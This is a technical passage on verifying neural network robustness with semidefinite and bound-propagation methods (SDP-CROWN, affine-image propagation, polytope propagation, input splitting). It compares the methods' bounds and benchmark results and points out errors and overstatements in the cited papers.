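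A verifier can get a ball for every layer with little computation. A ReLU layer never increases the distance between two points, and a weight matrix multiplies it by at most its spectral norm $\|W\|$, the largest singular value. The ball is therefore centred at the pre-activations that the network computes at the original input, and its radius is the input radius times the product of the spectral norms up to that layer.

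Earlier work has used balls and ellipsoids to bound whole layers. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) presents BCP, a training method that passes both a ball and a box through every layer but the last and intersects them. *Reach-SDP* (2020) fits an ellipsoid around the set of states that a controlled system can reach, with the ellipsoid's centre, orientation and volume as unknowns in the semidefinite program. The ellipsoid fits better than a region computed from a product of norms, but each ellipsoid requires solving a semidefinite program.

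### A linear bound with one extra parameter

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, use the ball inside a verifier of the CROWN family. At each layer of its backward pass, such a verifier has a vector of weights $c$ on the outputs $z$, and it needs slopes $g$ and an offset $h$ such that

$$c^\top z\le g^\top x+h\qquad\text{for every }x\text{ in the region.}$$

Normally both come from the lines for the individual neurons. SDP-CROWN keeps those slopes but computes the offset from the ball.

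The offset follows from a short multiplier argument. Write each pre-activation as $x_i=z_i-z_i^-$, as in the completely positive formulation, and add the ball constraint with weight $\lambda/2$:

$$c^\top z-g^\top x\le\sum_i\big[(c_i-g_i)z_i+g_iz_i^-\big]+\tfrac\lambda2\left(\rho^2-\|x-\hat x\|^2\right).$$

The squared length is a sum over neurons, so the right-hand side splits into one term per neuron. If neuron $i$ is active, its term is $(c_i-g_i+\lambda\hat x_i)z_i-\tfrac\lambda2z_i^2$, and if it is inactive, the term is $(g_i-\lambda\hat x_i)z_i^--\tfrac\lambda2(z_i^-)^2$. Both are parabolas that open downwards. Replacing each by its maximum gives the offset

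$$h=\frac12\left(\lambda\left(\rho^2-\|\hat x\|^2\right)+\frac1\lambda\sum_is_i^2\right),\qquad s_i=\max\{c_i-g_i+\lambda\hat x_i,\;g_i-\lambda\hat x_i,\;0\}.$$

Chiu and colleagues derive the same formula from the dual of a semidefinite relaxation. The formula holds for every $\lambda>0$ and all slopes $g$. It adds only one parameter per layer, $\lambda$, whereas a full semidefinite program has on the order of $n^2$ unknowns per layer. The verifier tunes $\lambda$ and the slopes together by gradient steps.

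The paper's formula for the centre multiplies the weight matrices together but leaves out the ReLUs, so it needs correcting before anyone implements it. For example, if a single input lies within $\tfrac12$ of $-1$ and passes through two layers with weight 1, the second pre-activation is always 0, but the printed formula puts it in $[-1.5,-0.5]$. This is probably a misprint, since the correct centre is just as easy to compute.

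### The factor of √n and its conditions

When the ball is centred at zero, the best $\lambda$ gives

$$h=\rho\,\big\|\max\{c-g,\,g,\,0\}\big\|_2,$$

with the maximum taken entry by entry. Chiu and colleagues prove that no smaller offset is valid for the same slopes. The lines for the intervals $[-\rho,\rho]$ have the offset $\rho\|\max\{g,0\}\|_1$, and with the slopes of those lines the two vectors inside the norms are the same. The comparison is then between the sum of a vector's entries and its Euclidean length. The sum can be up to $\sqrt n$ times the length, which happens when all $n$ entries are equal and positive. If only one entry is positive, the two are equal and the ball gains nothing.

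The theorem therefore covers one ReLU layer with a ball centred at zero, and it limits the improvement in the offset to a factor of at most $\sqrt n$. (The paper once has "at least" by mistake.) The certified bound can improve by less. If the objective is the sum of $n$ outputs over the ball, the ball constraint gives the exact maximum, $\sqrt n\,\rho$, and the interval constraints give $\tfrac12(n+\sqrt n)\rho$. The ratio is $\tfrac12(\sqrt n+1)$, which is 5.5 for 100 neurons, compared with the theorem's limit of 10 for the offset. In the two-neuron network, the offset falls from $\sqrt2$ to 1 and the bound from $2.41$ to 2.

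In the paper's own worked example, the ball tightens the bound by a factor of exactly $\sqrt2$, but exact intervals would achieve the same without it. The inputs lie within distance 1 of $(1,1)$, and the objective amounts to maximising the absolute difference between the two inputs. Interval propagation puts the second-layer pre-activations in $[-2,2]$, which gives a bound of 2, and the ball lowers this to the true value, $\sqrt2$. The exact intervals are $[-\sqrt2,\sqrt2]$, and with these the ordinary lines also give $\sqrt2$.

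When the ball is not centered at zero, its bound can even be looser than the interval's. A ball in one dimension is an interval, so the formula applies to the earlier single-neuron examples. On $[-1,3]$ with slope $\tfrac34$, the formula gives an offset of $\tfrac78$, while the straight line through the endpoints has $\tfrac34$. On $[1,3]$ with slope 1, it gives $\tfrac18$ instead of 0. The semidefinite program had the same two gaps without triangle cuts and fixed-sign equations. *SDP-CROWN* closes both in its appendix by adding the triangle cut to the ball.

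### What a full semidefinite program already contains

A full lifted relaxation with a ball as its input set doesn't need these layer balls. Compare every variable with its value on the run at the centre of the input ball. For a neuron with centre values $\hat x$ and $\hat z$, the three ReLU conditions imply

$$Y[(z-\hat z)^2]\le Y[(z-\hat z)(x-\hat x)],$$

and positive semidefiniteness then gives $Y[(z-\hat z)^2]\le Y[(x-\hat x)^2]$. It also ensures that multiplying by $W$ increases the total squared deviation by at most a factor of $\|W\|^2$. Every feasible lifted matrix therefore already satisfies each ball whose radius comes from spectral norms.

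So the ball is a local constraint that mostly helps verifiers that treat neurons separately. It gives bound propagation part of the coupling between neurons that the lifted matrix already provides. A ball or ellipsoid can help a full semidefinite program only if its radius comes from a more accurate method.

### Results on networks with small Lipschitz constants

Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN on 200 images per network, with Euclidean balls as input sets. In the table below, the attack column again gives the share of images that survived an attack, and "norm product" is the simple certificate that multiplies the spectral norms. Times are averages per image.

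| Network | Radius | Attack | α-CROWN | Norm product | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 1.0 | 54% | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 29% | 32.5% (2.5 s) |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.3 | 84.5% | 0% (17 s) | 77.5% | 81.5% (12 s) |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 0.3 | 84% | 0% (66 s) | 77% | 79.5% (88 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 24/255 | 55.5% | 7.5% (3.8 s) | 39% | 49% (12 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5% | 0% (8.7 s) | 33% | 49.5% (16 s) |
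| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 24/255 | 47% | 24.5% (5.8 s) | 36.5% | 42.5% (10 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 24/255 | 52.5% | 6% (4.4 s) | 33% | 43.5% (9 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 24/255 | 50.5% | 22.5% (9.2 s) | 39.5% | 46% (25 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% (47 s) | 47.5% | 63.5% (73 s) |

MNIST is the standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The largest network has about 65,000 neurons, far more than the full semidefinite programs in the earlier sections can handle.

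SDP-CROWN's gains over α-CROWN are very large, but α-CROWN is a weak baseline for Euclidean balls. The norm product achieves most of the same gain and takes at most 1.2 seconds in total for each network. SDP-CROWN improves on it by 2.5 to 16.5 percentage points. The networks also suit the method, because Chiu and colleagues retrained all of them to keep the product of norms small. This retraining lowers ordinary accuracy. The MNIST ConvSmall network classifies 87.5 percent of test images correctly, while a network with the same layers and no such training reaches 98.5 percent.

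Verifiers that split neurons into cases did better than α-CROWN but much worse than SDP-CROWN on most networks. On CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, the best of them certified 6 percent in 282 seconds per image. The exception is the MNIST MLP, where three of them certified 36 to 41 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for SDP-CROWN.

BM-Full, a full semidefinite solver, could handle only the MLP. It certified 53 percent and took about 0.3 hours per image, roughly 400 times as long as SDP-CROWN. A linear program with the same neuron bounds and input ball certified 9 percent. Comparing these two runs isolates the effect of semidefinite coupling unusually well, and SDP-CROWN closes only about half of the 44-point gap. The paper therefore overstates how closely its bounds approach those of full semidefinite methods on the one network where they can be compared.

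The 53 percent may be slightly too high. In a later paper by an overlapping group, an attack on this MLP at the same radius failed on only 50.5 percent of images. The later paper reports the same shares for α-CROWN, the norm product and SDP-CROWN, which suggests that it used the same network and images. BM-Full relies on a nonconvex low-rank factorisation, so, like the two-column method described earlier, it needs a separate proof of optimality. The difference between 53 and 50.5 percent is five images out of 200, so it hardly affects the comparison with the linear program.

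### When the weights stretch the ball unevenly

A weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, long in some directions and short in others. The enclosing ball has to be as wide as the longest direction everywhere. Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac32&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},$$

a matrix that *SDP-CROWN* uses as an illustration. It maps the unit disc to an ellipse with half-axes $1.62$ and $0.62$, so the enclosing disc is $2.62$ times too wide in the short direction. An axis-aligned ellipsoid, with a separate radius for each neuron, fits better, and the paper's appendix allows for it. With the paper's rule, its half-axes here are $0.85$ and $1.90$. (The figures printed in the caption are different and too small to enclose the ellipse.)

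Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, express this loss as a condition number. Rescale the layer's pre-activations so that the axis-aligned ellipsoid becomes a unit ball, and rescale the previous layer in the same way. The rescaled weight matrix has largest singular value $\sigma_{\max}=1$. In the direction of its smallest singular value, the true set reaches only $\sigma_{\min}$ from the centre, but the ball reaches 1. The region is therefore too wide by the factor

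$$\mathrm{cond}=\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}.$$

For the example this is $1.62$. Each further layer encloses a set that is already too large, so the errors can build up.

The condition number does not fully explain why SDP-CROWN works on some networks and not on others. The MNIST ConvSmall network and the ordinary network with the same layers both turn 784 pixels into 3,136 pre-activations in their first layer. The image of the input ball is therefore flat in at least 2,352 directions, and the condition number is infinite for both. The networks differ in the product of norms, which is $1.14$ for the first and $1{,}132$ for the second. Excess width in a flat direction does little harm while the ball is small, and at the tested radii a plain ball around the outputs would have a radius of about $0.34$ for the first network and 170 for the second.

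### Keeping the affine image

The remedy in the 2026 paper is to keep the tilted set. Let $y$ be the outputs of the previous layer, and suppose they lie in an ellipsoid with centre $\hat y$ and half-axes $d$. The new region for the pre-activations is

$$\{\,Wy+b:\ y=\hat y+Du,\ \|u\|\le1\,\},\qquad D=\mathrm{diag}(d),$$

intersected with the old intervals and the old axis-aligned ellipsoid. For the first layer this affine image is exact. In later layers, the only error in it comes from the region for $y$.

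The derivation of the offset barely changes. Give each neuron its own weight $\lambda_j>0$, let $\Lambda=\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)$, and define

$$M=DW^\top\Lambda WD.$$

If $\sigma I-M$ is positive semidefinite, then every point of the affine image satisfies $\sum_j\lambda_j(x_j-\hat x_j)^2\le\sigma$. Adding this inequality with weight $\tfrac12$ and maximising neuron by neuron, as before, gives

$$h=\frac12\left(\sigma+\sum_j\left(\frac{s_j^2}{\lambda_j}-\lambda_j\hat x_j^2\right)\right),\qquad s_j=\max\{c_j-g_j+\lambda_j\hat x_j,\;g_j-\lambda_j\hat x_j,\;0\}.$$

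The full theorem has further multipliers for the intervals and for the old ellipsoid.

Each choice of the $\lambda_j$ is itself an axis-aligned ellipsoid around the image. The verifier thus no longer fixes one ellipsoid per layer in advance, but fits a new one to each objective. For the matrix above and the objective $z_1+z_2$, whose true maximum is 2, slopes of one half give these bounds:

| Region for the pre-activations | Certified bound |
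|---|---|
| Exact intervals | 2.144 |
| Ball of radius 1.62 | 2.144 |
| Ellipsoid with half-axes 0.85 and 1.90 | 2.042 |
| Affine image | 2 |

The ball is no better than the intervals here. The last row uses $\lambda=(1,\tfrac13)$ and $\sigma=1$, which give an ellipsoid with half-axes $1$ and $1.73$. It has a larger area than the ellipsoid in the third row, but it is narrower where width matters for this objective.

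The second change is that the 2026 version optimises the slopes directly, treating $g$ as a free vector. SDP-CROWN takes the slopes from α-CROWN, whose upper line for an unstable neuron is always the triangle cut. That line is the best one for a box, but it need not be for a smaller region. The offset formula is valid for any $g$, and *SDP-CROWN* mentions this optimisation as a possible extension.

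### Scaled diagonal dominance

Requiring $\sigma I-M$ to be positive semidefinite takes the most computation. The matrix $M$ has a row for every variable of the previous layer (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image), and the verifier would have to enforce the condition again at every optimisation step. SDP-CROWN in effect avoids this by using the crude choice $\sigma=\|WD\|^2\max_j\lambda_j$, which leads back to a ball or a fixed ellipsoid.

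Chiu and colleagues' 2026 paper uses a sufficient condition from Gershgorin's theorem, which bounds the eigenvalues of a matrix by its row sums. For any positive numbers $l_i$, it is enough to take

$$\sigma=\max_i\left(M_{ii}+\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{l_j}{l_i}|M_{ij}|\right).$$

The verifier optimises the scaling $l$ along with everything else. For instance, $\lambda=(1,1)$ in the example gives

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

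With $l=(1,1)$ the formula gives $\sigma=3$, and with the best scaling it gives $2.618$, the largest eigenvalue of $M$. In general, the best scaling gives the largest eigenvalue of the matrix whose off-diagonal entries are $|M_{ij}|$, so the method then loses accuracy only by ignoring the signs of the $M_{ij}$. At $\lambda=(1,\tfrac13)$ the off-diagonal entries are zero, so the method loses no accuracy.

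Convolutional layers suit this condition. Two inputs have a nonzero entry in $M$ only if some convolution window covers both, so for a $4\times4$ kernel each pixel interacts with at most a $7\times7$ neighbourhood. The matrix is sparse, its large entries tend to lie near the diagonal, and a graphics card can compute the row sums without storing the full matrix.

The same paper extends the theorem to other input sets. For a box, the sum of the row expressions replaces their maximum. The experiments use only Euclidean balls, and the method supports only ReLU networks.

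### Results on ordinary networks

The main test uses five convolutional networks trained without a limit on their Lipschitz constants. Their norm products range from 325 to 1,132, and the simple norm certificate fails on every image. In this test, SDP-CROWN combined ellipsoids with intervals. BICCOS is a verifier that splits neurons and adds cutting planes. The last column shows the affine-image method with splitting added.

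| Network | Radius | Attack | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | With splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small NOR | 0.15 | 98% | 30.5% (112 s) | 42% (8.4 s) | 69% (10.1 s) | 86.5% (26.7 s) |
| MNIST CNN-small ADV | 0.25 | 98.5% | 3.5% (147 s) | 33% (7.8 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 96.5% (7.0 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR | 8/255 | 75.5% | 25% (104 s) | 34.5% (7.4 s) | 51.5% (21.1 s) | 61.5% (40.3 s) |
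| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 13.5% (123 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (24.6 s) | 49% (49.1 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 13.5% (116 s) | 14.5% (7.3 s) | 37.5% (20.9 s) | 42% (43.0 s) |

α-CROWN certified at most 5 percent on any of them, in about 2.5 seconds per image.

The paper's abstract gives the improvement over the best earlier verifier as 17% to 57.5% without splitting and 27% to 63.5% with it. The table shows that these are percentage points, since the smallest gain without splitting is from 34.5 to 51.5 percent and the largest is from 33 to 90.5 percent. The figures with splitting compare a method that splits neurons to the best earlier result of any kind, which is usually SDP-CROWN without splitting. Nobody ran SDP-CROWN with splitting, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra gain comes from the new bounds.

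In these runs, the affine image replaces the looser region only in the first layer. It is plausible that one layer makes so much difference, since the first layer is where the affine image is exact and an error there affects every later layer. During splitting, the method keeps the affine image's multipliers fixed at their values from before the first split, so it computes the computationally intensive term only once.

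### Better region or better linear bound

The new method changes the region and the slopes at once, but two comparisons help to separate them. One is a second run of the nine networks with small Lipschitz constants, where both versions use the same propagated ball. The certified share rose by 2 to 11.5 points, with the largest gain on the MNIST MLP, from 32.5 to 44 percent. The region did not change, so the gain must come from the linear bound, mainly the free slopes. (The new formula also contains the triangle cuts, which may deserve part of the credit.)

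The other is an ablation that adds the changes one at a time and plots the average certified margin over 20 images and all nine wrong classes. On the networks with large Lipschitz constants, free slopes alone improved on SDP-CROWN, adding the affine image with $l$ fixed at 1 improved the margin again, and optimising $l$ gave the tightest bounds. The differences grew with the radius. On the networks with small constants, the three variants gave nearly the same margins, as one would expect if the ball is already a good fit. The better region therefore helps on ordinary networks, separately from the free slopes. How much of the 17 to 57.5 points it accounts for is unknown, because the ablation measures average margins, not the share of images certified.

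## How accurate the neuron bounds must be

Most local constraints take a pair of neuron bounds as given, and they can help a lot or hardly at all depending on those bounds. Halving the width of an interval centred at zero halves the largest output error of a ReLU neuron. For a tanh neuron, it reduces the largest error by about seven eighths if the interval is short. Narrowing an interval slightly can also fix the sign of a ReLU neuron's input.

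### Why propagated intervals widen with depth

Interval bound propagation bounds each layer's neuron values with a box, which includes combinations of values that the network cannot produce. The method then computes the next layer's box as if these combinations were possible, and that box adds more impossible combinations. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche call this the wrapping effect in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*.

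Take two inputs in $[-1,1]$ and a network that applies the same weight matrix in every layer,

$$W=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

with biases large enough to keep all neurons active. Since $W^2$ is the identity, every second layer reproduces the inputs up to a constant, and the exact half-width of each interval there is 1. Interval propagation multiplies the half-width by $\sqrt2$ in every layer. After ten layers it gives 32.

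The bounds may loosen less per layer with other weights. A later ReLU can cut off part of the excess, but interval propagation never recovers the dependence between neurons once it has dropped it.

### Better bounds and what they cost

Interval propagation needs only one pass through the network, while a verifier of the CROWN family makes a separate backward pass from each layer whose neurons it bounds. In the ten-layer example, the backward passes give the exact intervals, because the linear bounds on active neurons are exact and the terms cancel. Unstable neurons still loosen the bounds somewhat.

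The next method, a linear program, takes more computation. It uses all three sides of each neuron's triangle at once, and a verifier solves two programs per neuron, one for the lower bound and one for the upper. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) note in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* that bound propagation is a special case of this linear relaxation. The linear program's bounds are therefore at least as tight when both methods use the same bounds on earlier layers.

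The most expensive option is to solve two semidefinite programs per neuron, layer by layer. To see what they can add, attach a neuron with pre-activation $h=z_1+z_2-2.5$ to the two-neuron network with $x_1=s+t$ and $x_2=s-t$. The bounds on $z_1+z_2$ from the first section give these upper limits for $h$:

| Source of the bound | Upper limit of $h$ | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 1.5 | unstable |
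| Linear relaxation | 0.5 | unstable |
| Lifted relaxation | −0.09 | always inactive |
| Exact | −0.5 | always inactive |

Only the semidefinite bound is accurate enough to remove the neuron. This bound is worth computing separately, even though a semidefinite program for the whole network contains the same first-layer constraints and so already keeps the mean of $h$ below $-0.08$. A negative mean does not force the output to be zero, and the second-moment formula would still allow $\max(0,h)$ a mean of up to $0.94$ on the propagated interval and $0.55$ on the linear one. Once a separate program has proved that $h$ is never positive, the verifier can add the equation $z=0$, which the larger program's constraints do not imply.

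Few verifiers compute their neuron bounds with semidefinite programs, because an interior-point solver needs time of order $n^6$ and memory of order $n^4$ for a network with $n$ neurons. Dathathri and colleagues instead get the bounds from bound propagation and impose them as interval constraints in every layer. They then solve the program with a first-order method whose memory use grows only linearly with $n$. On an adversarially trained convolutional network for handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, their method certified 88 percent of images, compared with 1 percent for linear relaxations. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255, it certified 40 percent, compared with 6 percent. These figures date from 2020, but they show that a semidefinite verifier can do well with bounds that take fairly little computation.

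That solver also uses the neuron bounds to give a valid certified bound whenever it stops. When every variable is scaled so that its interval is $[-1,1]$, the current multipliers may violate the matrix inequality by an eigenvalue of size $\mu$. Raising the multiplier of every interval constraint by $\mu$ repairs the inequality and loosens the certified bound by at most $\mu/2$ per variable. In the original units, raising a multiplier by a fixed amount loosens the bound in proportion to the square of the interval's width, so narrow intervals also give a tighter bound when the solver stops early. Validity matters when a verifier computes the neuron bounds themselves this way, because an invalid bound in one layer can invalidate every result after it.

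### Polytope propagation

Khalife and colleagues compute semidefinite bounds layer by layer, but describe each layer by a polytope rather than a box:

$$\mathcal P=\{z: Az\le b\},$$

where $z$ is the vector of the layer's outputs. Each row of $A$ is a direction chosen in advance. For each direction $a$, one semidefinite program computes an upper bound on $a^\top z$ over the permitted inputs, and this bound becomes the corresponding entry of $b$.

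The first directions are the coordinate vectors and their negatives, which give an upper and a lower limit for each output. With these alone, the polytope is a box, and the next step is ordinary interval propagation from a better starting point. Khalife and colleagues therefore suggest adding two families of directions. One consists of the right-singular vectors for the largest singular values of the next weight matrix, which are the directions the next layer stretches most. The other consists of the vectors $\pm e_i\pm e_j$, which limit sums and differences of two outputs.

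For each neuron in the next layer, with weights $w$ and bias $\beta$, two linear programs then find the minimum and maximum of

$$w^\top z+\beta\qquad\text{over }z\in\mathcal P.$$

The verifier intersects the result with the propagated interval, removes any neuron whose sign is now fixed, and moves on to the next layer.

In the two-neuron network, the coordinate directions give $0\le z_1\le2$ and $0\le z_2\le2$, so the linear program still puts the upper limit of $h$ at $1.5$. Adding the direction $(1,1)$ gives $z_1+z_2\le2.41$ and lowers the limit to $-0.09$. The same direction can also tighten the bounds on other neurons. For a pre-activation $z_1+\tfrac12z_2$, it lowers the upper limit from $3$, which the box gives, to $2.21$. The exact maximum is $2$.

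A verifier could also use the rows of the next weight matrix as directions. The semidefinite programs would then bound the next layer's pre-activations directly, at least as tightly as the linear programs can. This takes two programs per neuron, about as many as the coordinate directions require, but it does not bound the current layer's outputs individually.

The programs for the hidden layers use the exact ReLU conditions for single neurons and the bounds found so far. Khalife and colleagues add constraints linking different neurons only in the final program for the output, because otherwise too many programs would need heavy computation.

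### Results for collision avoidance

The test networks come from ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and five outputs. The table gives the width of the interval for the first output, averaged over the benchmark's networks. Times for the semidefinite programs are per output bound, and those for the other tools are per network.

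| Method | Average width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ReLU conditions, propagated intervals | 182.2 | 8.3 s per bound |
| The same, plus coupling between neurons | 128.2 | 239 s per bound |
| The same, plus polytope propagation | 93.1 | 258 s per bound, excluding propagation |
| NNV (star sets) | 332.0 | 5.9 s per network |
| α-CROWN (linear bounds) | 373.3 | 3.1 s per network |
| CORA (zonotopes) | 5,241.5 | 0.16 s per network |

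The first reduction, from 182.2 to 128.2, comes from coupling constraints that use no local information. These constraints, imposed on blocks of up to ten neurons, are from the complete global set of Vahedi Noori and colleagues and hold for every pre-activation. Only the reduction from 128.2 to 93.1, or 27 percent, comes from tighter neuron bounds. The ratios are similar for the other four outputs.

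Even the first row of the table uses propagated intervals, both as quadratic constraints and to remove neurons whose sign is fixed. The table has no row for a program without neuron bounds, so it does not show how much local constraints contribute in total. It also leaves out polytope propagation without the coupling constraints. That combination might be useful in practice, since coupling makes the final program almost 30 times slower.

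The neuron bounds improved far more than the output bound did. Their average width was 39.3 percent smaller than with interval propagation in the fifth hidden layer and 61.9 percent smaller in the sixth. A semidefinite program already accounts for some of the dependence between neurons that interval propagation ignores, which may be why the output bound improved less.

The 258 seconds exclude a substantial amount of solver time. Khalife and colleagues used the coordinate directions and 25 singular vectors per layer, and the average solver time per direction rose from 0.03 seconds in the first layer to 14.2 in the sixth. If none of the 50 neurons drops out, the sixth layer alone needs at least 125 programs, or about half an hour of solver time, although the programs can run in parallel. All ten output bounds use the same directions, so they share this solver time.

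Adding the pairwise directions made the deepest layer's intervals 96 to 98 percent narrower than those from interval propagation. But 50 neurons have 4,900 such directions, and solving for all of them at 14.2 seconds each would take about 19 hours. Khalife and colleagues give no output widths for this version.

In a separate test, supplying α-CROWN with the neuron bounds from polytope propagation narrowed its output intervals by about 33 percent. A reduction of that size would narrow the first output's interval from 373 to about 250, which is still wider than the 182 from the simplest semidefinite program. Accurate neuron bounds therefore help a linear verifier considerably, but they do not replace the coupling that a semidefinite program provides. The polytope bounds also take much longer to compute than α-CROWN's usual 3.1 seconds.

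### Splitting the input set

Dividing the input set into parts narrows the neuron bounds even with the same bounding method. The verifier bounds the output on each part, and the largest of these bounds is valid for the whole set. Smaller parts give narrower intervals in the first layer and usually in every later layer, so all the local constraints tighten and more neurons have a fixed sign.

Which input to split matters. In the two-neuron network, halving the interval of $s$ or $t$ gives these upper bounds on $z_1+z_2$, whose true maximum is 2:

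| Split | Interval propagation | Linear relaxation | Lifted relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 2.41 |
| $s$ at zero | 4 | 2.67 | 2.41 |
| $t$ at zero | 3 | 2.67 | 2.19 |

Splitting $s$ does not improve the lifted relaxation's bound of $2.41$, because the lifted matrix that gives this bound has $s$ fixed at 1 and remains feasible on the half $[0,1]$. All the variance is in $t$, which has mean zero and second moment 1, so splitting $t$ excludes this matrix.

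Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, study this kind of splitting for linear and semidefinite programs. They prove that it never loosens the semidefinite bound for one hidden layer. For a part $[l',u']$ of an input interval $[l,u]$, the cap on the variance at mean $a$ satisfies

$$(u'-a)(a-l')\le(u-a)(a-l),$$

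so every lifted matrix that is feasible on the part is also feasible on the whole.

They also look for the best place to cut. The total variance of the inputs is zero when the relaxation is exact and at most $\tfrac14\sum_iw_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the width of input interval $i$. When a cut splits a single input's interval, this limit is smallest if the parts are equal. If all $n$ inputs have the same width, halving one of them lowers the limit by a fraction $3/(4n)$, which is 15 percent for five inputs and 0.75 percent for 100.

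Their rule for choosing which input to split is less convincing. It selects the input whose interval extends furthest from zero, so it would split $[9.9,10]$ before $[-5,5]$, even though $[-5,5]$ has far more variance to remove. The rule comes from a worst-case error estimate that improves on only one of the two halves, while the certified bound is the larger of the two halves' bounds. All the intervals in their experiments had the same width, so this weakness was less likely to affect the results.

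The next table shows how much one split tightened the semidefinite bound on random two-layer networks, with 100 neurons in the first layer and five in the second, at an input radius of 0.5. Each entry comes from a single network.

| Inputs | Normal weights | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.85% | 3.44% |
| 10 | 1.98% | 5.47% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 1.06% |
| 40 | 0.49% | 0.74% |
| 80 | 0.02% | 0.84% |
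| 100 | 0.03% | 0.51% |

The gain from a split generally shrinks as the number of inputs grows, as the variance calculation suggests, while the computing time roughly doubles. Depth mattered less than the number of inputs. With five inputs and two to six hidden layers of ten neurons, one split tightened the bound by 5.3 to 19.9 percent. With one such layer the gain was 1.1 percent, probably because the unsplit program was already nearly exact. These percentages measure the change in the bound, so they don't show how much of the relaxation gap the split closed.

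The later journal version, *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2025), presents the partitioning as part of a branch-and-bound search, which keeps splitting the parts it cannot yet certify.

Khalife and colleagues used such a search to verify three ACAS Xu properties on all the networks to which they apply. Property $\phi_1$ requires the first output to stay at or below 1,500. Properties $\phi_3$ and $\phi_4$ require that the first output is not the smallest, so at least one of the differences $y_2-y_1,\dots,y_5-y_1$ must be at most zero. A single program can prove this by finding nonnegative multipliers $\lambda_i$, not all zero, such that

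$$\sum_{i=1}^4\lambda_i(y_{i+1}-y_1)\le0$$

for every input in the part. A weighted sum cannot be at most zero if all the differences are positive. The proof works even when different outputs fall below $y_1$ at different inputs, which four separate programs could not handle without a split. If the program fails, the verifier splits the part again.

Khalife and colleagues also point out that the bounds from polytope propagation on the full input set remain valid on every part, so the verifier needs to compute them only once. But these bounds don't tighten as the parts get smaller. To keep the benefit of splitting, the verifier can run interval propagation on each part and intersect the resulting intervals with the original bounds.

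### Splitting or richer constraints

Halving all five ACAS Xu input intervals produces 32 parts. If the simplest semidefinite program takes 8.3 seconds on each part, bounding one output over all of them would take about 266 seconds, compared with 239 seconds for one unsplit program with coupling. The split version would probably take less time than this estimate, since more neurons have a fixed sign on the smaller parts. It isn't known which option gives the tighter bound, because Khalife and colleagues report neither output widths after splitting nor the number of parts in their proofs.

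Halving the interval of each of $n$ inputs produces $2^n$ parts, far too many for an image with 784 pixels. Richer constraints also require a lot of computation on large networks, but their number grows polynomially. Changing the relaxation can also tighten the bound much more than splitting does. On the six-layer random network of Anderson and colleagues, splitting left the linear bound at about 327,000 and doubled the computing time. The unsplit semidefinite program gave a bound of about 3,245 in 1.19 seconds, compared with 0.75 seconds for the unsplit linear program.

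For networks with many inputs, splitting inside the network is more practical than splitting the input region. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* divides the range of a weighted combination of network variables, and solves auxiliary semidefinite programs to find the limits of that range. The branch-and-bound method of Lan and colleagues also splits such combinations, and can provably close the gap completely. The number of parts can still grow exponentially, but it does not depend directly on the number of pixels.

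A relaxation that is quick to compute can also outperform a slower one by using many more splits. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes a parallel bound-propagation method that optimises its splitting parameters and won the 2021 verification competition. According to the overview, the method was faster than semidefinite relaxations and certified more images on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Results were more mixed in Lan and colleagues' comparison with β-CROWN, where each approach certified more images on some of the networks.

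## When added bounds make the program harder to solve

In exact arithmetic, adding a valid constraint can never loosen the optimal bound. But a solver has limited precision and time, so it may return a bound far from the optimum or no bound at all. A verifier can therefore certify fewer images after adding a valid constraint, even if the constraint tightens the optimal bound.

### Strict feasibility

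Semidefinite verifiers usually call an interior-point solver, which searches only among positive definite matrices, whose eigenvalues are all positive. The solver adds a penalty $-\log\det Y$ that grows without limit as an eigenvalue of $Y$ approaches zero. It then gradually reduces the penalty's weight to approach the optimum from the inside.

The lifted program is strictly feasible if at least one feasible lifted matrix is positive definite. If there is none, the penalty is infinite at every feasible matrix, and the solver has no interior points to move through. If the lifted program and the multiplier program are both strictly feasible, both have optimal solutions with the same value, so the solver can stop once the two programs' values are close. If either program is not strictly feasible, a gap may remain between the values, or the multipliers may grow without limit.

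### Equations for fixed-sign neurons

The squared equation for an always-active neuron, which is part of DeepSDP's local ReLU constraints, destroys strict feasibility. Let the neuron have pre-activation $x=w^\top y+b$ and output $z$. Let $q$ be the vector with $1$ in the position of $z$, $-w$ in the positions of $y$ and $-b$ in the position of the constant. Then

$$q^\top Yq=Y[(z-x)^2]=0,$$

but a positive definite matrix has $q^\top Yq>0$ for every nonzero $q$. A single such neuron is enough to make every feasible lifted matrix singular.

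This is also why a proof that uses products of $z-x$ with other variables needs an ever larger multiplier on the squared equation as its bound approaches the exact one.
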